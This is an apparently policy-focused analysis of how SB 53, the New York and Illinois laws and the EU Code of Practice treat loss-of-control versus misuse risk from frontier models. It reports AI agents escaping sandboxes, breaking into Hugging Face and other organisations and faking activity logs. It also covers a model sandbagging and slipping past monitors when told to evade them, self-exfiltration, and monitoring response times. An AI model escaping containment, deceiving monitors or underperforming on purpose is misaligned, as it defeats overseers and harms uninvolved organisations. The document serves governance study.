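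OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but was fairly easy to get, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the system, and the recorded agents could not react to the new monitors.

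A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That was fast enough to investigate while the run continued, but an agent can do a lot in 18 minutes. OpenAI also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The time between the first bad action and the order to stop therefore matters more than how quickly the control works.

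### Reasoning that monitors can read

Part of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

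These findings make the reduction in flags harder to interpret. If the monitors relied partly on Astra's reasoning, the model may have received fewer flags because it behaved better, because its reasoning revealed less, or both. Better behaviour is probably part of the explanation, since an agent's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning and Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But a developer can't prove this from the flag count alone.

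The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as "deeply worried" by the decline. He said chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI concluded in its overview that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Developers can also damage readability by accident. If the program that scores a model during training can see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. OpenAI had previously exposed several models' reasoning to graders by mistake. It found no clear loss of readability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

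### The written safety argument

The company needs a written argument that combines this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

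IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. An outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI kept these commitments.

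The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, however, so they don't supply the argument the company needs before it sells its agent. Measure 7.2 of the Code does require such an argument. The signatory's report must give a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code does not require the formal structure of a safety case.

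For the coding agent, the justification would rest on some mix of three claims: the agent can't reach anything dangerous, monitors would catch an attempt in time, or the agent wouldn't try. The first claim, containment, is the easiest to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A successful escape is as easy to recognise as a successful jailbreak, but a failed attempt is less conclusive because the model could have held back on purpose.

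Customers buy agents to work on their files and use the internet, which a sandbox would restrict. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. Sandboxing, the safeguard with the best evidence, is therefore least available at release, when the developer has to justify its decision to the AI Office. A CBRN filter does not have this problem, because testers attack the same filtered product that customers use.

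### How well the Code guides developers of agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act itself deals fairly little with people misusing agents, but that the Code requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures. They are more critical of the Act's approach to oversight, arguing that it assumes systems have clear limits and stable risks once in use, which poorly suits agents that adapt and work largely without people.

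The text of the Code supports their view of misuse well. Measure 5.1 mentions jailbreaks, filters, refusals and vetted users, and the security appendix even specifies the strength of encryption. Their criticism of oversight applies less fully to the Code than to the Act. Signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its life for loss of control as well as misuse, and the Code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk.

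The Code still gives developers of agents little practical help with oversight. Measure 5.1 doesn't state which actions should need a person's approval, how often someone should check a long job, or how quickly the developer must be able to stop it. OpenAI's guidelines begin to answer such questions for training runs. One argument for leaving these details out of the Code is that a 30-minute limit that suits today's agents may be far too slow for the next generation. The AI Office could instead rely on the Code's state-of-the-art standard, but developers could then dispute whether a method designed for training also suits a released product.

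### Security against thieves and the model itself

Commitment 6 covers security against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects given its models' current and expected capabilities. SB 53 leaves more to the developer, whose framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

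The Code defines outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. A developer could hire a similar team to test its defences. The definition does not specify whether the attackers have AI help, which could let ten people do much more than they could when the drafters wrote it in 2025. This minimum also does not include state attackers, but a developer whose model would interest foreign governments should probably include them among the attackers it expects.

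The Code's insider threats include AI models as well as people. Its glossary lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies or transfers its own weights out of secure storage, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Appendix 4.4 requires protection against models that try to escape or carry out sabotage. The Code sets no capability benchmark for models equivalent to its ten professionals and €1 million, so the developer has to judge how capable a model it must defend against.

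Appendix 4 sets objectives and gives a specific measure for each. A signatory may depart from the measure if an alternative achieves the same objective. Many of the measures work against both people and models:

| Measure | Against people | Against a model |
|---|---|---|
| A register of everywhere the weights are stored | Helps find missing or unapproved copies | Helps find copies the model made |
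| Alerts when weights go to an unmanaged device | Catches an employee copying them | Catches an agent using an employee's account |
| Encryption of stored weights | Makes stolen files unusable without the key | Does the same for files the model copies |
| Limits on output from interfaces to the weights | Slows theft | Slows self-exfiltration |
| Sandboxes around models | Contain malicious code that a user gets the model to run | Keep the model away from its weights and outside networks |
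| Checks for tampering with training data | Can reveal a saboteur's changes | Can reveal changes made by another model |
| Background checks on staff | Screen out some spies | No direct effect |

The Code presents sandboxes specifically as a safeguard against self-exfiltration. OpenAI currently uses a sandbox to limit what the model may do, a virtual machine to separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers to cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxes alone were not enough for highly capable models, so it also monitors the models.

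A company can therefore meet many of its security duties for both risks from one budget. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by Astra "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", and it added stricter isolation and encrypted saved versions of the model. Counting all of this as misuse spending, because theft is the familiar threat, would understate what the company spends on loss of control. Some measures still address mainly one risk, such as background checks, which do little to control a model, and sandboxes, which do little to stop an employee who already has the encryption keys.

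Commitment 6 also has an exemption that makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A signatory does not have to apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, since he could download a better one for free. But a weaker model inside a company may have access to source code, passwords and other models' training data that the downloadable model lacks. The existence of a better model elsewhere does not protect against harm if the weaker one misbehaves.

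Measure 5.1 still applies to an exempt model, so a signatory that concluded from its own risk assessment that the model might escape would need appropriate safeguards, which could well include a sandbox. Without the exemption, Appendix 4 would have required a sandbox or an equivalent from the start. As downloadable models improve, more of the models that companies use internally will qualify for the exemption.

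## Duties covering models used inside the company

Developers may use a new model to write software and run experiments for weeks or months before releasing it, and some models are never released. California's SB 53 has rules for this internal use, which New York and Illinois copied with a few changes. The rules address loss of control more directly than anything else in the state laws, but they leave most of the details to developers, whose reports to the state are confidential. It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that developers never release.

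### Why internal use matters more for loss of control

An attacker outside the company can't use an unreleased model without stealing it or recruiting someone with access to it. Loss of control doesn't require an outsider, and the opportunities for it may be greater inside the company than anywhere else, because a model there may work on the program that monitors it, the data used to train its successor, or the tests its successor must pass. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests, with no customer involved.

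Some developers already rely heavily on their models to write code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. People are unlikely to read all of that code closely. Suppose engineers closely read one in 20 of a model's changes, chosen at random. If the model slipped in five changes that weakened its monitoring, there is about a 77% chance that engineers would read none of the five closely. Automated checks would help, but the same model may have written them.

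Internal use also creates some misuse risk, because employees and contractors can have bad intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over eleven months. The risk per person is probably lower than with anonymous customers, because a company knows who its contractors are and can check their backgrounds, but 133 million chats is a lot of use without bioweapon filters.

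### What SB 53 requires

Two of the ten topics in a large developer's framework concern internal use. Under section 22757.12(a)(4), in AGORA's archived copy, the developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The provision treats extensive internal use as comparable to release, which is sensible if the main danger is loss of control.

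SB 53 does not define "extensively". A trial by 20 engineers probably doesn't qualify, and routine use by the whole research staff probably does. It is harder to classify a model that only one team uses but that can start training runs and edit the monitoring software. The word seems to refer to the amount of use, but the danger depends at least as much on what the model can access. A developer could include a binding definition based on access in its framework.

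Under (a)(10), the framework must cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the only one of the ten topics that mentions a model working against its developer, and none of the ten mentions weapons or any other specific kind of misuse.

Section 22757.12(d) also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. If a company began using a model on 2 January and sent its next summary on 31 March, the state might not learn of the risk until 88 days later, and the company could have released the model by then.

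Section (d) requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment of internal use, but it doesn't require the developer to carry one out. That duty has to come from the framework. If the framework provides for one internal-use assessment a year, three of the four summaries might contain nothing new. The summaries also don't have to discuss models that evade oversight, which only (a)(10) mentions, so a developer could submit a summary of its latest assessment even if that dealt entirely with rogue employees.

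Unlike the provision on public release reports, (d) doesn't list what a summary must contain. The Cal OES web page that links to its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the provision and adds no content requirements. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. The main limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements, so a developer can submit a short, vague summary but can't knowingly describe a serious risk as trivial.

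### Uses and companies that may fall outside the duties

"Internal use" has no definition either, which matters most for testing and training. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities. A developer could therefore argue that a model that escapes during training or a test was still in development, not in use. Running a model on the company's computers probably counts as using it, whatever the purpose. The general duties to assess and limit catastrophic risk apply either way, but a developer that took the narrower reading might leave testing and training out of its three-monthly summary, though that is when an agent is most likely to surprise it.

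Contractors raise a similar problem. Under SB 53, giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a public report. If Anthropic's contractors were doing that kind of work, their exchanges were not deployment, and it is debatable whether they counted as "internal" use. Illinois widened the exception to include access for research.

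The revenue threshold creates a larger gap, because revenue is a reasonable proxy for how many customers could misuse a model but a poor one for what the model could do inside the company that built it. A well-funded company could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. The state would not require that company to have a framework or to report regularly on its internal risks.

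### What New York and Illinois changed

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly) keep all three provisions. New York requires more detail in the framework, and the other differences are mostly in timing and who can see the summaries.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summaries | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Schedule other than every three months | Developer specifies it | State office must agree | Developer specifies it; the agency may have to agree |
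| Sharing summaries with other agencies | No express power | Office may share them, and must consider sending them to the attorney general | No express power, but the attorney general appears to have access |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The punctuation in Illinois's text leaves unclear whether "agreed upon by the Agency" applies to the whole schedule or only to the written updates that follow it. New York's wording is clearer, and it prevents a developer from choosing a yearly summary over the office's objection.

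New York's office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could set a standard for the summaries, for example by requiring each one to list the oversight mechanisms a model had evaded, the access the model had at the time and the changes the company then made. Companies would probably send much the same document to all three states, so a New York standard could improve what California receives.

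From 2028, the yearly audit in Illinois will cover the internal-use duties. An auditor will be able to check whether a developer sent its summaries and followed the internal-use part of its framework.

### What stays confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. CalMatters (2025) noted that the final law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

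Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision omits the summaries. The office's annual public-safety report, which starts in 2027, covers only incidents. The law doesn't clearly forbid sharing a summary, but an official who found one alarming would have no express authority to send it to a legislator.

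New York and Illinois give their agencies more discretion over what to report. The agencies' annual reports may include any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so an agency could describe general trends in internal use without naming companies. Both states still protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. New York's exemption from public records requests cites the wrong section for the summaries, but this looks like a drafting error because the Act also requires a way to submit them confidentially.

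There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A useful summary might explain which actions the company's monitors miss, and a thief or a hostile government could exploit that information. A future model might also learn about the weakness if the summary ended up in its training data. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but outside researchers can't notice when a confidential summary leaves out something important, so Cal OES would need staff who could.

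### Unreleased models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this wording would exclude much of the internal use that the American laws cover.

Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so neither statement settles the question.

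The Code takes a broader approach and covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The effect depends on what the company does with the model:

- If the company has released the model in the EU and also uses it internally, the duties apply, and the signatory has to consider risks from both kinds of use.
- If the company plans to release the model later, the position is less certain. METR describes the Act as binding companies whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU", and the Code supports that reading. A company could still rely on the exclusion for research. In practice, the AI Office might learn about months of internal use only when it receives the report that is due before release.
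- If the company never releases the model, the argument for applying the Act is weakest. The AI Office could argue that a model which writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that product. The company could reply that its engineers would have written the same code more slowly.

The Code may indirectly give the AI Office some information about unreleased models. When a signatory reports on a model it is about to release, Measure 7.1 requires it to describe how it uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 covers the signatory's plans for developing the model further, including with help from other AI systems. An unreleased model that helped train or test the released one could therefore appear in the report, but describing its role falls far short of fully assessing whether it might escape control.

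The Code is voluntary, so if the Act does not cover an unreleased model, the AI Office would have little basis for fining a signatory that did not apply the Code to it. SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly because it defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it.

### What developers have published

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers sabotage by AI models and loss of control as well as CBRN and cyber risks, and it describes a tiered system for evaluating models against these categories. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow this framework, so its binding commitments at least include loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control. OpenAI notes that its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute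 thresholds, so it could apply to an internal model trained with too little compute to fall under SB 53.

The most detailed public account of internal risk comes from Anthropic's Risk Reports, published under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The reports began with a pilot in October 2025, in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. METR and Anthropic's own stress-testing team reviewed the result. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the pilot on 20 August, more than a month before SB 53 became law, so it was not responding to a legal duty. The bill was already before the legislature, however, and may have had some influence.

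A fuller report followed in February 2026. Anthropic said its system cards mainly analyse what a model can do, while the new report also covers security controls and other safeguards. The broader coverage is useful for assessing loss-of-control risk, which depends on access and monitoring as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months, close to SB 53's default schedule.

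Anthropic's August 2026 report included findings that a company might prefer to keep private. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, so Anthropic could legally have confined its account of Model 2's risks to the confidential summaries. According to Benzinga, the company also wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. A doubling is one of the tests in its threshold for automated research.

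The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it "did not have to disclose", provided it was not silently leaving out the worst of it. Readers can't fully check that condition, because Anthropic removed text from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that would increase misuse risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Its technical staff could read the full version, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

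Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's policy also lets the trust approve the reviewers. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for the summaries that developers send to Cal OES.

### Whether these duties offset an emphasis on misuse

California's legislature wrote a separate duty for models used inside the company, where loss of control matters most, and explicitly mentioned evasion of oversight. New York and Illinois kept this duty. Legislatures concerned only with misuse would have had little reason to include it, so it is good evidence against the claim that the text of the state laws emphasises misuse risk over loss-of-control risk.

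They are much weaker evidence that the laws make developers spend more on loss of control. A developer chooses how deep its assessment goes and can comply with a brief summary of it. Anthropic's 186-page report goes well beyond that, but Anthropic had begun moving toward such reports before SB 53 required anything, and other companies have no duty to do the same.

Public pressure may also lead developers to focus on misuse more than on the risks of internal use. SB 53 makes developers publish their risk assessments when they release a model, which is also when misuse by outsiders becomes possible. Journalists and rival companies can compare those reports and criticise a weak bioweapons test. The reports cover loss of control too, but developers describe the months of internal use before release mainly in summaries that the public can't read. A developer worried about its reputation therefore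 has more reason to improve the work that outsiders will see.

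## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong, whereas the scheduled summaries of internal use describe risks that a developer has already assessed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the best known of these break-ins. But the Code's reporting rules very likely covered it, because they list cyberattacks and apply even when nobody gets hurt.

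### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

Section 22757.11(d), in AGORA's copy of SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, results in death or bodily injury.
- Realised catastrophe: a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control: losing control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
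- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that developers can be required to report before anyone is harmed. Suppose a developer finds that a customer has spent three months using its model to plan the release of a pathogen, and the police arrest him before he finishes. The developer would not have to file an incident report with the state. It might have to if the model had spent those months hiding its actions from the developer's monitors.

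Once harm has occurred, the threshold for reporting is also lower for loss of control than for misuse. A developer must report even a single injury caused by losing control of its model, but it has to report harm from someone misusing the model through an ordinary account only if that harm meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

The weights category could apply to both risks, since either a thief or the model itself might take the weights. But even if a gang stole the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under this category until someone was hurt.

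An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes that answered opponents' concerns narrowed some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". A press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gives "model-enabled CBRN threats" as an example of a reportable incident, but under the enacted text a threat alone is not reportable.

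### Deadlines in the three states

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it covers less than it seems to. A stolen model that is about to cause its first injury doesn't yet meet the definition. Deception is the only category in which the rule could produce a warning before anyone is injured.

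New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to report an incident, starting in 2027. All three states define the incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI. The two newer laws will therefore bring faster reports of the same narrow set of incidents.

California's reports can also be very short. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a company could file a report if an AI agent entered its systems. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

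### The exception for tests of deception

SB 53 does not require developers to report deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" because they run such tests on purpose. When OpenAI told its Astra model to evade monitoring, a successful evasion was a test result. A duty to report every such result would overload Cal OES and might lead developers to test less. The exception should also cover tests that give a model a chance to deceive without telling it to, as long as the testers were looking for deception.

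The exception is narrower than some press accounts suggest. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But "this behavior" in the exception means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, and their reading is better. On KQED's reading, a test of one ability would exempt any deception that happened during it from reporting. Because unreleased models are tested much of the time, that could exempt much of their deception.

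The exception also applies only to the deception category. If a model escaped control during a test and injured someone, the developer would still have to report it.

### What the Code requires

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
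| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory sends the report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough.

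The five-day category treats misuse and loss of control alike. It covers an attack on a hospital whether a criminal carries it out with a model's help or an agent does so without being asked. It also covers a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if the copy never does anything.

Measure 9.3, however, does not cover one early sign of loss of control. If a model deceives its developer and switches off a monitor, but engineers catch it before anything else happens, none of the four results has occurred. The signatory might have to update its report on the model, but no incident deadline applies. SB 53 could cover this case as deception. But the Code covers thefts, escapes and cyberattacks that SB 53 covers only once they cause much worse harm.

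The Code also requires much more detail. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role in them and the signatory's response. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause and any failure of the safeguards.

### A definition written for AI systems

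The Code lists more harms than the AI Act does, and a provider could dispute whether the Act supports the addition. Article 55 requires providers of *models* with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an *AI system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

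A model becomes part of a system when someone, often a company other than the model's provider, adds the software through which people or other programs use it. The provider has only a fairly weak argument that it need not report a fault in a customer's product because the incident is in the customer's system. That reading would leave Article 55's reporting duty with very little to apply to, and courts tend to avoid readings that deprive a provision of its effect.

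The list of harms that defines a serious incident suits products that fail in use, such as a diagnostic tool that misses tumours. Read literally, it does not cover a model copying itself to an outside server or breaking into a company's systems without damaging anything, although the AI Office would learn a great deal about systemic risk from either event.

The Code deals with both objections. Measure 9.3 depends on whether the signatory's model was involved, regardless of who built the system around it, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's harms. The Commission in effect accepted this approach in August 2025, when it confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply. But its decision did not change the definition in Article 3(49), which the EU's Court of Justice could still read literally.

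Signatories have agreed to the wider list, so the dispute matters most for Meta, which did not sign. If Meta's agent caused no serious harm to property and reached no personal data, Meta could argue that it had nothing to report. OpenAI, which signed, would have had five days to report the same facts.

### Which incidents were reportable

The table applies both regimes to three cases where agents acted without being asked and one where people misused a model. Apart from Cal OES's view on Hugging Face, the answers are interpretations.

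| Incident | SB 53: Cal OES, 15 days | The Code: AI Office, 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception, in which case by 4 August | Very likely, by 25 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, disclosed 30 July 2026 | Very likely not | Probably, if the breaches count as serious; by 4 August at the latest |
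| OpenAI models access Australian government data, June 2026 | No, unless they deceived OpenAI | Possibly, within five days of OpenAI learning of it |
| State-backed hackers use Claude for espionage, September 2025 | No | Very likely, within five days of Anthropic learning of it |

### Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains why the deception category did not apply.

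No one is known to have been injured, so deception was the only category that could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their investigation. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a secret message board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

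The incident would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet, because a break-in with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Snow called the summer's break-ins the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models compromising uninvolved companies' live systems on their own. If hundreds of agents attacking another company did not show increased risk, probably little short of a disaster would.

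Whether OpenAI had a duty to report seems debatable, and Cal OES gave its answer about two weeks before the strongest evidence for such a duty came out. Arnold and Llerena object more generally to the category, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or showed greater risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

OpenAI has more to explain under the Code. According to its incident report, it discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so its first report under the Code would have been due by 25 July. The AI Office's enforcement powers began eight days after that deadline, but the duty to report had applied for almost a year. OpenAI could argue that the unreleased model involved was still in research and therefore outside the Act, but that argument would not work for the other model,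 GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

A full report under the Code would also cover matters that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, did not. The Code's final report must address failures of safeguards, and the AI Office can ask for more information. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. They looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May.

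According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED does not name the authorities, so it is unclear from its article whether OpenAI reported to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told the August hearing that the company had found three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude's instructions had included the false statement that it had no internet connection. The three organisations involved also had names very similar to those of the test's fictional targets.

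On this account, Claude attacked the wrong organisations because it believed it was still in an exercise. It did not deceive Anthropic, so none of SB 53's categories fits. Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If it also falls outside the legal definition of one, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required Anthropic to report an incident involving it.

The Code is more likely to apply, because these were unauthorised intrusions into real companies. Anthropic could argue that the intrusions were not serious, since Guru said no customer data was affected. The AI Office would have a good counterargument, because the models got into live systems of organisations that had no part in the test.

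The breaches went back as far as April, according to Anthropic's disclosure, but a deadline that runs from discovery would have started only in July. A company that rarely checks its logs could therefore go months after a breach before its deadline starts. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to have methods for identifying serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them decide how often and how thoroughly to look.

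### Government websites in Australia and a website in Germany

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its handling of the Hugging Face incident and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on the case.

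Access to confidential data must be reported under SB 53 only if it involves an injury, a catastrophe or deception, but it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Neither Measure 9.3 nor the Act's definition expressly limits incidents to those inside the EU, but OpenAI could argue that a breach of Australian systems was a matter for Australia.

That argument would fail for another incident. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. If Reuters is right and the breach was serious, OpenAI probably had to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning what had happened. Reports to the AI Office are not public, so the lack of public disclosure isn't evidence that OpenAI failed to report it.

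### Two cases of human misuse

Guru also described a misuse case from September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. She said the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, notified the victims, worked with the authorities and published an account.

SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same case would very likely not be reportable under it today. The group's members deceived no one on the model's behalf, and the model was working for its users, so neither loss of control nor deception applies. The campaign also caused no known harm near the level of a catastrophe. Under the Code, it was a cyberattack that heavily involved a signatory's model. The same five-day deadline would have applied if Claude had attacked the organisations on its own initiative.

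AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit by British Columbia, which alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting. A shooting by a person is outside SB 53's incident list, however many people die, because it involves no CBRN weapon, no unsupervised crime by a model and no loss of control. The Code allows ten days to report a death, but only if the model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly. The allegation, as AFP describes it, is that OpenAI failed to report the user's activity, which would not be enough to show that a model's involvement led to the deaths.

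### Whether anyone has filed a report

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. He did not answer directly, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the known incidents had come from voluntary disclosures, not a legal duty to report. His office had since briefed frontier developers on their obligations. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether any exist.

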